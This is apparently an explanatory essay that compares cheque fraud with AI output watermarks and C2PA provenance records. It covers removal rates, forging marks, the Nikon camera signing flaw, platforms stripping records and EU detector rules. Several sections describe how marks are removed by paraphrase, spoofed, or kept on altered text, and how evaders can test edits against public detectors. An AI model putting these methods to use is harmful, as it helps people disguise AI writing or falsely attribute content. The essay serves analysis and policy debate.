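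His strongest point is about rewording, and the paraphrase tests largely support it. He makes the same mistake about secrecy as Gleichauf and Geer, since only the key has to stay secret. *TextSeal2* describes how a company could publish one of two keys for a weaker public test and keep the other private.

Anthropic has not yet opened its detector to everyone. A public detector would help an attacker, but perhaps not enormously. In the Sandcastles experiments, attackers would have removed 36% of marks instead of 26%, before any review of quality, if they could have stopped at the lowest detection score.

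*Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) reports that less than two weeks after Anthropic announced its watermark, a developer had released a tool that he said could remove it. Edwards considers text watermarks inevitably vulnerable, but expects them to remain effective in ordinary use because most people won't bother with such tools. She doubts that the tool puts Anthropic in breach of the AI Act, because the Act requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible.

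One objection to Goedecke is that a thorough rewrite may produce a different text. Anthropic says it is arguable whether a text is still AI-generated once somebody has replaced every word. Goedecke concedes much the same about rewriting by hand. That seems fair, since a student who rewrites a whole essay has done a good deal of the work. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer a suitable standard, which is that avoiding detection should take about as much effort as producing the text without the watermarked model.

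The objection is much weaker if a machine does the rewriting, because the user has spent only a few seconds and an AI still wrote the words, even if it was a different one. Even without a watermark, careful readers and detection software can often recognise AI writing by its style, as Goedecke points out in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*.

### Why removal rates range from 10% to 100%

The published rates can all be correct, because the researchers gave attackers different tasks and counted success differently.

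| Study | Marked text | Attack | What counted as removal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues, average | Three watermarks, large model | Seven kinds of repeated editing | Score close to that of unmarked text | 26% |
| The same, after human review | The same | The same | Also at least as good as the original | 10% |
| The same, best combination | SIR only | One sentence at a time | Before and after human review | 75% and 49% |
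| Tamim and Khan | Two green lists, 50 tokens | One automated paraphrase | A detected mark fell below the threshold | 100% |

The difference is partly due to text length, since the marks in Tamim and Khan's short texts were easy to lose. But extra length doesn't help much against a successful random-walk attack. Zhang and colleagues found that the watermark score kept rising with length in unattacked text but levelled off in text they had attacked.

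The required quality matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues accepted a slight loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4, and started from text written by a small model. The Sandcastles volunteers compared the edited texts with those of a much larger model, which a weak editor would find harder to match.

Some watermarks are also undetectable before anybody attacks them. In Meta's tests of five methods on 200-token answers, detectors caught 81–91% of unedited watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. The rate for SynthID-Text fell from 89% to 50% when the researchers used speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft several tokens for it to check. A study that counted every missed text as a removal would count half of those answers as successful attacks, even though nobody had edited them.

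For a teacher, the most relevant test would be to paste a whole essay into a free chatbot, as a student might, and ask it to reword everything. Liang and colleagues came closest by having ChatGPT rewrite watermarked text once. The rewrite hid most of the marks for every watermarking method they tested.

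## Can a digital mark be forged?

People strip watermarks to pass AI writing off as human, whereas forgers put marks where they don't belong, such as a company's watermark on a threat its model never wrote, or a camera maker's signature on a picture no camera took. All three cheque crimes have digital versions, but some are easier than others. Counterfeiting a digital signature is practically impossible, which was never true of any safeguard on paper. Getting a genuine device to sign something false is much easier, and a photographer did it with a Nikon camera in 2025.

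### Counterfeiting a signature

A forger can trace a drawer's signature from an old cheque, but a digital signature is different for every file.

To make a digital signature, software first calculates a hash, a short number that depends on all of the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The software then uses a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds, to turn the hash into the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make new ones.

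If a forger copies the signature from a real photograph and attaches it to a fake, the checking software calculates the fake's hash, finds that the signature doesn't match it, and rejects the file. Lavay's gangs could forge a cheque signature from a few cancelled cheques, but collecting more digital signatures doesn't help a forger. Cryptographers call a scheme unforgeable only if someone who can get any number of other messages signed still has a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a new one.

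The guarantee against forgery depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve. A large quantum computer could break the signatures in common use, and C2PA mentions future support for signatures designed to resist such an attack.

A C2PA record applies this method to a file's history. For a picture made with ChatGPT, it works roughly as follows.

1. The software writes assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds and requires two in every record: one describes actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other contains the hash of the picture.
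2. It gathers the assertions into a claim, which ties them to a signer.
3. It signs the claim with OpenAI's private key.
4. It includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the matching public key is OpenAI's.
5. Later, a checking tool recalculates the hash, tests the signature, and traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

The trust list is meant to stop forgers who make their own keys. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a record that names OpenAI, but no authority on the list will certify those keys. When Goedecke checked, the list held only 26 certificates.

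Even a valid record can't reveal anything the signer left out, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out.

### Counterfeiting a watermark

Statistical watermarks are much easier to counterfeit. In most schemes the detector key also produces the mark, so anyone who obtains the key can mark whatever they like. A forger may not need the key, because every watermarked text contains a little of the pattern. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) forged green-list watermarks by working out which words were green, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025). Other researchers trained a second model to imitate the mark. *RLSpoofer* (2026) notes that this usually required either knowledge of the watermarking method or many examples, up to 10,000 in one case. These requirements would deter a prankster, but probably not an organised campaign.

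It is hard to say which watermarks are easiest to forge. *MarkSec* (2026) compared attacks in a common setup and found that which attack appeared strongest depended on the kind of watermark, the quality the text had to keep, and what the attacker could do. A high success rate against one watermarking method is therefore weak evidence about another.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of pictures, sound and video, rates signed records, but not watermarks, as resistant to forgery. Microsoft isn't neutral, because it helped to found C2PA, which publishes a standard for signed records, but the mathematics supports the ranking.

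Unlike cheque forgers, who want money, someone who forges a watermark would mostly be shifting blame, for example by making a company seem responsible for abuse that somebody else wrote. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues also warn in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* that an attacker could mark so much human writing that nobody could depend on the detector.

### Changing what a marked file says

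A digital signature exposes alteration much as safety paper did, and it produces similar false alarms. A damp hand could discolour a genuine cheque. Likewise, when a website recompresses a picture, the hash no longer matches even though the picture looks the same (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026).

A forger can't repair a hash the way cheque forgers could repaint a tint, so they have to find something the signature doesn't protect. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found two such gaps in C2PA. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves a photo's location outside the protected part of the file, which C2PA allows so that people can later delete the location for privacy. The researchers inserted a false location, and a checking tool displayed it without a warning. They were also able to replace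 the time-stamp on a signed picture, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. These gaps resemble the blank space on a cheque that let a forger turn "six" into "sixty".

Krawetz is a prominent critic of C2PA, but the researchers demonstrated both changes on real files. They found fault with how C2PA uses cryptography, not with the cryptography itself, and they say version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions.

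A text watermark has the opposite weakness. Designers build it to survive editing, so it survives harmful edits as well as harmless ones. If a model writes a 200-word summary that includes the sentence "The inquiry found no evidence of fraud," someone could delete the word "no" and the watermark would probably still be detectable.

| Version | Meaning | Signature on the text | Green-list watermark |
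|---|---|---|---|
| The inquiry found no evidence of fraud. | Original | Valid | Detected |
| The inquiry found no sign of fraud. | Almost unchanged | Broken | Still detected |
| The inquiry found evidence of fraud. | Reversed | Broken | Still detected |

Ideally, the mark would survive if an editor replaced "evidence" with "sign" but disappear if the editor deleted "no". Neither method does this. If 125 of the summary's 200 words were green, as in the earlier example, its score was 3.5. Deleting "no" removes one word and may change the colour of the next, so the score falls to about 3.3 at worst.

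The altered summary is like a raised cheque, which has a genuine signature and a false amount. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* describes an attack by Pang and colleagues (2024), who changed a few words of watermarked text or inserted hate speech into it. The watermark remained detectable. A company that treated every detection as proof of authorship would accept responsibility for other people's words. Anthropic instead warns that somebody may have changed marked text, or combined it with other material, after Claude processed it.

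An and colleagues (2025) tried to tie the mark to a text's meaning by training a model to respond when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does. This reportedly improves the trade-off between making the mark survive edits and using it to detect them, but doesn't remove it.

The designer of an image watermark can choose which edits it survives. Young and colleagues distinguish "fragile" watermarks, which mild changes invalidate, from "robust" ones. A company that wants to label AI pictures needs a robust mark, but a mark that survives cropping remains even when somebody crops out an important part of the scene.

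### Watermarks that anyone can check

If a company is accused in court of producing a harmful text, it shouldn't be the only one able to test for its watermark. Publishing an ordinary detector key would solve that problem but let everybody forge the mark. Fairoze and colleagues avoid this by hiding a digital signature in the wording, so that anyone can check the mark with the public key but only the company can sign.

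The model first writes a short opening as usual, and the software signs the opening's hash. The software then hides the signature, which was 328 or 360 bits long in the tests, in the text that follows. It has the model generate the next block of 16 or 32 characters and hashes the block. If the hash doesn't give the required bits, the model generates another version of the block. With one bit per block, about half of the attempts succeed. A checker later recovers the bits from the text, reassembles the signature and tests it against the opening.

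Some blocks can't carry the right bit. After "Tyrannosaurus", for example, the model will almost certainly write "Rex". The longer version of the signature therefore includes spare bits, which let the checker correct up to two errors.

Hiding one signature took about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, or roughly 750 to 1,500 words, and the signature survives only if that stretch is left almost untouched. Each hash depends on the earlier blocks as well as its own, so changing a single word near the beginning scrambles about half of the bits after it, far more than the error correction can repair. A long document can contain several copies of the mark, and an editor has to spoil all of them to remove it. Fairoze and colleagues call this limited resistance to editing "weak robustness", and accept it partly because Zhang and colleagues proved that stronger robustness is impossible in general.

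So this mark is more like safety paper than an ordinary watermark. It would be nearly useless on an email or an essay that a student had lightly edited, but it could suit a long report that a company wanted to publish unchanged.

The protection against forgery is also limited. The signature directly covers only the opening, which was 16 or 32 characters long in the tests, and the proof guarantees only that a forged text that passes the check shares a stretch of that length with genuine output. A longer opening would strengthen the guarantee, but it would also lengthen the mark and make it easier to break. Because the checker accepts a document if any part of it contains a valid signature, somebody could add their own paragraphs to genuine output and the document would still pass.

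### Signing false things with a genuine key

Someone who controls a genuine signing key can forge a digital mark without breaking any cryptography, just as a thief with a stolen chequebook can forge a cheque without imitating the bank's printing.

Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could make an AI picture, strip its marks, and sign it with a key stolen from somebody's device, adding a statement that a camera took it. A checking tool will accept the picture unless somebody has noticed the theft and reported it. Young and colleagues consider keys in a well-run data centre much safer than keys in a camera, which its owner can experiment on at home. C2PA certificates now record how well the signing product protects its key, but this helps only if checking tools show that information to people.

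Nikon's camera could be made to sign false images without anyone stealing a key. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard, which was meant to protect people from falsified images. Within about a week, Nikon had confirmed a fault. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack had used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign a picture taken with another camera. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

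Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate all certificates issued since the launch. But cameras that already had certificates could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, which deleted the certificates.

Revoking the certificates should have exposed the fakes, but the available checking tools didn't look for revocation by default. When Horshack forced a tool to look, it rejected his pictures. Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's tool still reported the signature on one of them as valid more than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate. Another approved tool called it invalid, but didn't mention the revocation either. (They date the revocation to November 2025, whereas PetaPixel was already reporting it in September. Nikon may have revoked the certificates in stages.)

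C2PA made these checks optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is to ask a certificate's issuer about that certificate, which may reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer tools to download a list of all revoked certificates, which reveals less, but the standard forbids it. C2PA recommends that the signing software record the certificate's status when it signs. That wouldn't have caught the pug image, because Nikon hadn't yet revoked any certificates when the camera signed it.

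A bank usually loses money if it pays a cheque after the drawer has reported the chequebook stolen, so it has good reason to look at its list of stopped cheques. A website has much less to lose if it shows a revoked signature as valid.

The revocation also hurt honest photographers. A bank can stop stolen cheques by number and still pay the ones its customer wrote. But Nikon had to tell its users that the credentials on all their signed pictures could no longer serve as proof, presumably because it couldn't distinguish the genuine pictures from the fakes.

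Fixing the camera wouldn't stop people from staging a scene, or from photographing an AI picture on a screen, a possibility Goedecke raises. In both cases the camera correctly records that it took a photograph. Revocation doesn't help because no key has been stolen and the camera isn't faulty.

The same trick works in reverse to make human work look artificial. If somebody asks Claude to translate a speech, Claude chooses the words, so the translation can carry Claude's watermark even though every idea came from the speaker. An opponent could present the detector's result as evidence that an AI wrote the speech. Young and colleagues describe a similar attack on photographs, in which somebody uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real picture. The tool correctly records that it changed part of the picture, but a website that reduces this record to the label "AI" makes the whole event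 look fabricated. They suggest showing the original picture and the edited area so viewers can judge how much the edit matters.

### Records that disappear on the way

Forgers probably never target most provenance records. Ordinary handling, such as uploading a file, removes them, much as a paper watermark is lost when a bank clears a cheque using only an image of it.

The clearest test of whether C2PA records survive uploading is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025). Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record and posted it on eight platforms. They tested only one video, but all eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to see.

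Larger tests have measured whether platforms label AI content, but a platform can read a record, add a label and still delete the record. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that five platforms had labelled 169 of its 516 AI posts. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the International Press Telecommunications Council, the news industry's technical standards body, examines why platforms did not label some of these images and videos.

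| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI's and Google's, not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | None of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% | Some of Meta's |

Much of the failure seems to come from platforms not reading the marks rather than losing them. Meta's tool marked its pictures with older, unsigned metadata, which LinkedIn doesn't read. Instagram reads it but apparently doesn't read C2PA. Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one company's output entirely, which would explain their 67% if the posts were split about equally between the three companies. Platforms could fix these problems without advances in cryptography, and all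 of them except Instagram had improved since October.

Records are rarer still on news sites. In a July 2026 sample, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found them on only 15 of 6,845 images. Most of the other images probably never had one, so the low count reflects how few publishers and cameras sign pictures more than how many records get lost.

New rules may help. According to IPTC, companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to keep the marks in a file, where feasible, when their AI systems transform it. They must also forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata. From January 2027, a Californian law is due to require large platforms to preserve provenance data as far as technically feasible.

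A watermark can lead a checking tool to a stored copy of a lost record, but that doesn't prove the record belongs to the picture. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, the picture's hash matched the one in a signed record. Comparing the hashes catches a watermark copied onto a different picture, but a recompressed picture or a screenshot also fails the comparison. The watermark then shows where the picture probably came from, without the certainty the signature was supposed to provide.

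Somebody also has to be able to read the watermark. Indicator looked for the detectors that new laws require and reported the results in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (August 2026). Seven providers didn't appear to have a public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every image from its own generator.

A record can also become invalid even if nobody changes the file. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture that passed C2PA checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later. It came from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA's trusted time-stamps are meant to keep a record valid after its certificate expires, but somebody has to add one before then.

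## What a missing mark means

A bank will normally refuse a cheque that lacks an account number or a signature, so a forger has to supply both. But a website will usually show an AI picture whether or not it has a watermark, so someone who wants to pass the picture off as a photograph only has to remove the watermark or use a generator that never adds one.

This is the most serious objection to step 3, the claim that AI marks resemble the cheque's features in the respects that matter. In the cheque's history, criminals mostly learned to produce marks, because a cheque with missing features was usually worth less to them. A few marks were exceptions because they limited what the holder could do with the cheque, and an AI label works similarly. A thief with a crossed cheque would have been better off without the two lines, and a forger raising four dollars to forty would have been better off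 without the embossed "Not over fifteen dollars". But the thief still needed the rest of the cheque to look right, whereas an AI picture needs no mark.

### What we can infer from an unmarked item

Suppose 50 of 100 items are AI-made, the generators marked 60% of those, and 70% of the marks survive until somebody checks. Of the AI-made items, 30 started with a mark and 21 still have one. The other 29 are unmarked, like the 50 human-made items. If the detector has no false positives, it finds no mark on 79 items, and 29 of those, or about 37%, are AI-made.

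The checker began with a 50% probability that the item was AI-made, so the missing mark has lowered it only a little. Finding a mark is much more informative, since all 21 marked items are AI-made. A false-positive rate of 1% would barely change either result.

More generally, if generators mark a share c of AI items and a share s of the marks survive, a missing mark multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by 1 − cs. Here that factor is 0.58. If one item in ten were AI-made, a missing mark would lower the probability that an item is AI-made from 10% to about 6%. If nine in ten were, the probability would fall from 90% to 84%.

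The table gives the probability that an unmarked item is AI-made when half of all items are.

| Share of AI items marked | 30% of marks survive | 70% survive | 90% survive | All survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 44% | 42% | 41% |
| 60% | 45% | 37% | 32% | 29% |
| 90% | 42% | 27% | 16% | 9% |
| 100% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 0% |

Wider marking and better survival help equally, because the probability depends only on the product of the two rates. Both rates would have to exceed about 97% to bring the probability below 5%.

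The table's figures apply only if the checker can look for every company's mark. But each provider uses its own scheme and keys, and there is no shared way to test for all of them (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). If the checker has only one company's detector, and that company produced a third of the marked items, the 37% rises to 46%. Companies that signed the EU code must make their watermark detectors work together by February 2027, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

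The calculation also treats honest and dishonest users alike. Suppose five of the 50 AI items come from people who intend to deceive and make sure their items carry no mark. If every other AI item were marked, the detector would find 45 marks and leave 55 items unmarked. Only five of those 55 (9%) would be AI-made, but all five would come from the people who intend to deceive.

Readers may also trust unmarked items more than they should. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which people find items without a warning more credible when other items carry one, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports a similar result for AI labels on pictures. The labels made participants more sceptical of claims illustrated with labelled AI images, whether true or false, but more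 receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. Better watermarks wouldn't prevent these mistakes, because a genuine photograph can accompany a false claim.

OpenAI draws no definite conclusion when its public checker finds no mark on a picture, and Anthropic warns that text without a detectable mark may still have come from an AI.

Edwards worries that automated moderation will eventually treat a missing mark as evidence of deception. She cites a 2026 UK parliamentary briefing that found no major platform had yet begun to filter content by watermark. In the calculation above, a missing mark makes AI authorship slightly less likely, so a moderator would be wrong to find it suspicious unless honest work normally carried a mark of its own.

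### How many generators mark their output

The 60% in the example is only an illustration. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking rules applied. It found that 19 of them (38%) used machine-readable marks, though five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve of the 19 used metadata, which is easy to lose.

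| Kind of service | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|
| A company's own app, using its own model | 8 of 10 |
| An app that uses another company's model and says so | 6 of 15 |
| Open models on the sharing site Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| An own-brand app that doesn't name its model | 3 of 15 |

Most of the apps that named another company's model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both developers put watermarks in some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues often couldn't find the mark in services that others had built on those models.

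The share of AI pictures with a mark was probably higher than 38%, because a few large companies make many of the pictures. *SynthID-Image* (2025), for example, reports that Google watermarks all its AI-generated imagery. But hidden watermarks were still rare. *AI Watermarking* (2026) identifies only three companies that had deployed them by September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. That count is slightly too low, since Rijsbosch and colleagues had already detected a hidden watermark in pictures from Stability AI's own app.

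More companies mark their output now. Indicator found that some of the 13 large providers it examined had publicly committed to watermarking only after the European and Californian laws took effect. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers. Of the ten companies in the first row of the table, only OpenAI and Google had signed. But six of the other eight were already marking images in 2025, so a missing signature doesn't show that a company leaves its images unmarked. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of 50 generators since the law changed.

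Some AI output will still be unmarked even if every company complies. People who download an open-weight model can run it at home without the code that adds a mark, and they can keep using an old version if the mark in a later one is harder to remove. Rijsbosch and colleagues expect models to become easier to run at home as they get smaller.

A company also can't add a watermark to text that people copied out before marking began. Short text may lack one too. According to Freshfields, the EU code requires a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and many product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that.

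A detector can miss the mark in longer text even when nobody has edited it. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two small models, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector found the mark in 39% of 200-token passages and 56–59% of 400-token passages. At the 39% detection rate, if every generator marked everything and half of all passages were AI-made, 38% of the passages that appeared unmarked would be AI-made. That is about the same share as in the first example, where 40% of AI items never had a mark.

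Detection was worse for computer code. It was barely better than chance, partly because 25% to 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The researchers used a simple detector, so the companies' own systems may do better, but outsiders can't yet measure them.

### The market in removal tools

Developers released tools for removing Claude's watermark within days of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported on 13 August that one project had more than 4,500 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, on the software site GitHub. Stanciuc's *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (2026) reported that the most popular project had passed 14,000 six days later. American searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen by 60% in a week. These figures show a lot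 of interest, but not how many people used the tools or why.

Many of the tools removed only metadata or hidden characters. That can strip a provenance record from a file, but it doesn't affect Claude's text watermark. Anthropic says the watermark adds no hidden characters, and Nemecek and colleagues report that outside inspection of the text has so far found none.

SC Media reported that some developers admitted their tools couldn't yet do the rewording needed to disturb the watermark. Stanciuc says the most popular tool rewrites text, but with no guarantee that the mark is gone. Developers couldn't prove that their tools worked because Anthropic had not released its detector, and Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that the most popular tool worked.

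In October 2025, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three websites that promised to remove the visible logo from OpenAI's Sora videos, and all three succeeded. Customers could see that the logo was gone, just as a cheque forger found out at the bank whether his work was good enough. But someone who tries to remove an invisible watermark from text can't tell whether the tool worked, so a useless tool can become popular.

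This protects the watermark only from people who rely on such tools. A better-informed user can have another model paraphrase the text, or write it with an unmarked model.

Some of the demand for removal tools also came from people who did not want to deceive anyone. The developer of the most popular tool told Business Insider that he supported attribution but objected to a watermark that treats authorship as all or nothing. Even an accurate count of removals would therefore overstate the number of people trying to deceive.

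### Marking what is authentic

Despite the objection, step 3 is fairly strong for signed photographs. Camera makers and publishers can sign authentic pictures using the same C2PA standard that AI companies use for their own. A forger then wants to obtain the signature, just as a cheque forger wanted the bank's printed form. Horshack did this when he got a Nikon camera to sign an AI picture of a pug, which is much closer to cheque fraud than to stripping a watermark.

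A forger needs a digital signature only if people refuse pictures without one, and hardly anyone refuses them now. Printed cheque forms had the same weakness while some bankers still paid cheques written on plain paper.

The earlier calculation also shows when refusing unsigned pictures would make sense. Suppose 50 of 100 pictures are authentic, cameras signed 60% of those, and 70% of the signatures survive. An editor who refused every unsigned picture would reject 29 of the 50 authentic ones. If both rates were 97%, she would reject only about three. News sites are far below that level, since hardly any of their images carry a record.

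To get there, most phones and cameras would have to sign pictures by default, and editing software and websites would have to keep the signatures. Somebody would also need a reason to reject unsigned pictures. Insurers that rely on photographs might start fairly early, because they lose money when they pay a claim based on a fake.

Rejecting an unmarked photograph would also do more harm than rejecting a cheque, because a customer can write another cheque but a witness can't photograph the event again. Editors would probably make exceptions for important pictures, and forgers would try to exploit those exceptions.

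People who need to stay anonymous would be harmed most. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, which generally supports AI transparency rules. A documentary film-maker installs editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file contains her name.

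A film-maker who knows about the problem can currently turn the setting off or strip the record. If publishers refused unsigned footage, stripping the record would also prevent the clip from being published.

A signature doesn't have to identify a person. The records that Claude attaches to files, for example, don't identify the user, and a camera could sign a picture without naming its owner. But WITNESS warns that a government could, without any change to the C2PA standard, require journalists to register their identities before their work can carry verified credentials. A newspaper could help by checking the film-maker's original in private, removing her name and publishing the clip under its own signature, though she would still have to trust the newspaper to keep her name secret.

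## Does automatic checking break the comparison?

Many of the cheque's security features failed because busy tellers never looked at them. Software removes that problem. A website could test every picture the same way as it arrives, at little cost, and a forgery couldn't pass just by looking convincing. On this view, the cheque's history applies only to marks that people have to inspect.

But banks have read cheques by machine for more than sixty years, and criminals still forge them. Automation caught forgeries only once the bank's computer could compare a cheque's number with a record, such as the list of issued cheques a firm supplies for positive pay. A fast check is therefore of little use by itself. Whether it protects anyone depends on four other things.

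### What a check needs besides speed

Cheques have almost no secret that a forger lacks, because each one shows the drawer's signature and account number to whoever receives it. AI marks protect secrets far better. A private signing key never appears in the file it signs, and a detector key never appears in the text, although marked text reveals a little of the pattern. But a secret key only hinders people who want to add a mark or change what it certifies, and removing a mark doesn't require one.

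Banks have always been able to check a cheque against the account balance, and usually against a specimen signature. Positive pay adds a list of individual cheques. A watermark detector needs no record, which makes it cheap to run but means there is nothing to check a doubtful result against.

A cheque is worth nothing until the paying bank agrees to pay it, so a forger has to submit his work to the bank's checks. An AI picture can reach people without any such check, through a private message or a printed leaflet, and it has served its purpose as soon as they believe it.

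Those who check for AI content usually lose less from their mistakes than banks do. A bank that pays a forged cheque usually loses that sum, while a website that shows an unlabelled AI picture usually loses nothing. If a school wrongly accuses a student of using AI, the student suffers most of the harm.

The table scores each system from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The scores are rough judgments.

| | Secret | Record | Point to pass | Someone who pays |
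|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque | 0: visible on every cheque | 1, or 2 with positive pay | 2: the paying bank | 2: usually a bank |
| Text watermark | 1: leaks a little, and strippers don't need it | 0, or 1 if the provider logs its outputs | 0 | 0 |
| Image watermark | 1: the same | 0, or 1 if the provider keeps fingerprints | 0: few sites have to look | 0 |
| Signed record | 2, unless somebody steals or misuses the key | 1: the issuer can list revoked certificates | 1: some platforms read it, but files without one get through | 0 |

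AI marks are better protected by secrets than cheques are, but weaker on compulsory checking and on having a party with money at stake. The cheque has lasted for centuries with almost no secret, which suggests that those two things can make up for weak marks. One history can't prove that, and American household cheques show its limits. They pass through a bank that bears most losses, yet thieves still wash them.

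Some institutions could set up the routine checks that AI watermarks lack. A university that makes students submit essays through one website could check every essay there for a watermark, but it would need the cooperation of the companies that hold the keys.

### Who can use the detectors

Goedecke worries that people will adjust a text until a public detector finds nothing. OpenAI's detector missed 34% of 400-token passages after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms. If an evader made four versions of a passage, replacing different words each time, and each version had an independent 34% chance of passing, at least one would pass 81% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a passage with a strong watermark would tend to keep it in all four versions. Without the detector, the evader could still make the four versions but wouldn't know which one to use.

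A cheque forger could test his work only by presenting it at a bank, where failure might mean arrest. A public watermark detector allows free and often anonymous tests. A company can limit how many tests each person runs only if it keeps the detector on its own computers.

If the company restricts access instead, most readers can't check anything. A writer accused of using AI can't either, unless an approved organisation runs the test for him.

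The three large American companies have made similar choices. They let the public check pictures and other media but not text.

| Company | Text watermark | Other marks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regulators, police, media, researchers, schools and similar bodies, plus some business customers | Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed record |
| OpenAI | Researchers and expert organisations, approved case by case | Anyone can check images and audio, by hand or through an API |
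| Google | No public check announced with its new detector | Anyone can check images, video and audio |

Google's detector opened to everyone only recently. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced on 7 October a standalone site for identifying content made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. Previously, most people had to use Google's Gemini app or OpenAI's website, according to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. The site recognises SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and is due to support Apple's soon.

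The site's terms also weaken the claim that software can check every item at once. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google bars bulk queries. The ban hinders evaders, but it also prevents a social network from running all its uploads through the site.

Rijo quotes OpenAI giving another reason for restricting its text detector, "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". This concern is about honest users misreading the result, rather than dishonest ones testing their edits. The detector reports only whether it found OpenAI's watermark and doesn't identify the user. Li told 樊 that a detection is a clue to where a text came from, but can't show how much of it a person wrote.

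### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but the Act doesn't specify a method. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the official guidance, explains that a company may use one technique or several if the whole system meets those four requirements.

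Readers cannot see the machine-readable mark. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* says the duty to put a notice on the page falls largely on the organisations that publish the content. Their duty under Article 50(4) covers deepfakes and certain published text.

The Commission published the voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026, after consulting on two drafts, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content* (2026). The code is more specific than the Act. It requires two marks on most media, including text inside files such as PDFs, but only a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Logging is optional. Bontcheva and colleagues also set out rules for the detectors.

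- **Cost.** The company must provide a detector free of charge. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if its detector is expensive to run, but never regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society groups.
- **Access.** If the public may see the content, the public must be able to use the detector. For free-form text, the company may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts.
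- **Results.** Users must be able to download a signed result that includes a hash of the item tested, so that nobody can later attach the result to something else.

The exception for text detectors lets companies restrict access because text watermarks are less reliable, but only until better methods are standard. The companies will then have to open the detectors, and evaders will be able to test their edits. PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code* adds that the 200-token limit should also fall as methods improve.

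At present, somebody who finds an unfamiliar picture has to try each company's watermark system in turn, as IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026) notes. Under the code's interoperability rule, companies can address this by adopting a standard way to send a query to the right detector and return the answer, putting a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the detector, building a shared detector, or finding another solution that works as well. Google's site is already close to a shared detector for companies that use SynthID.

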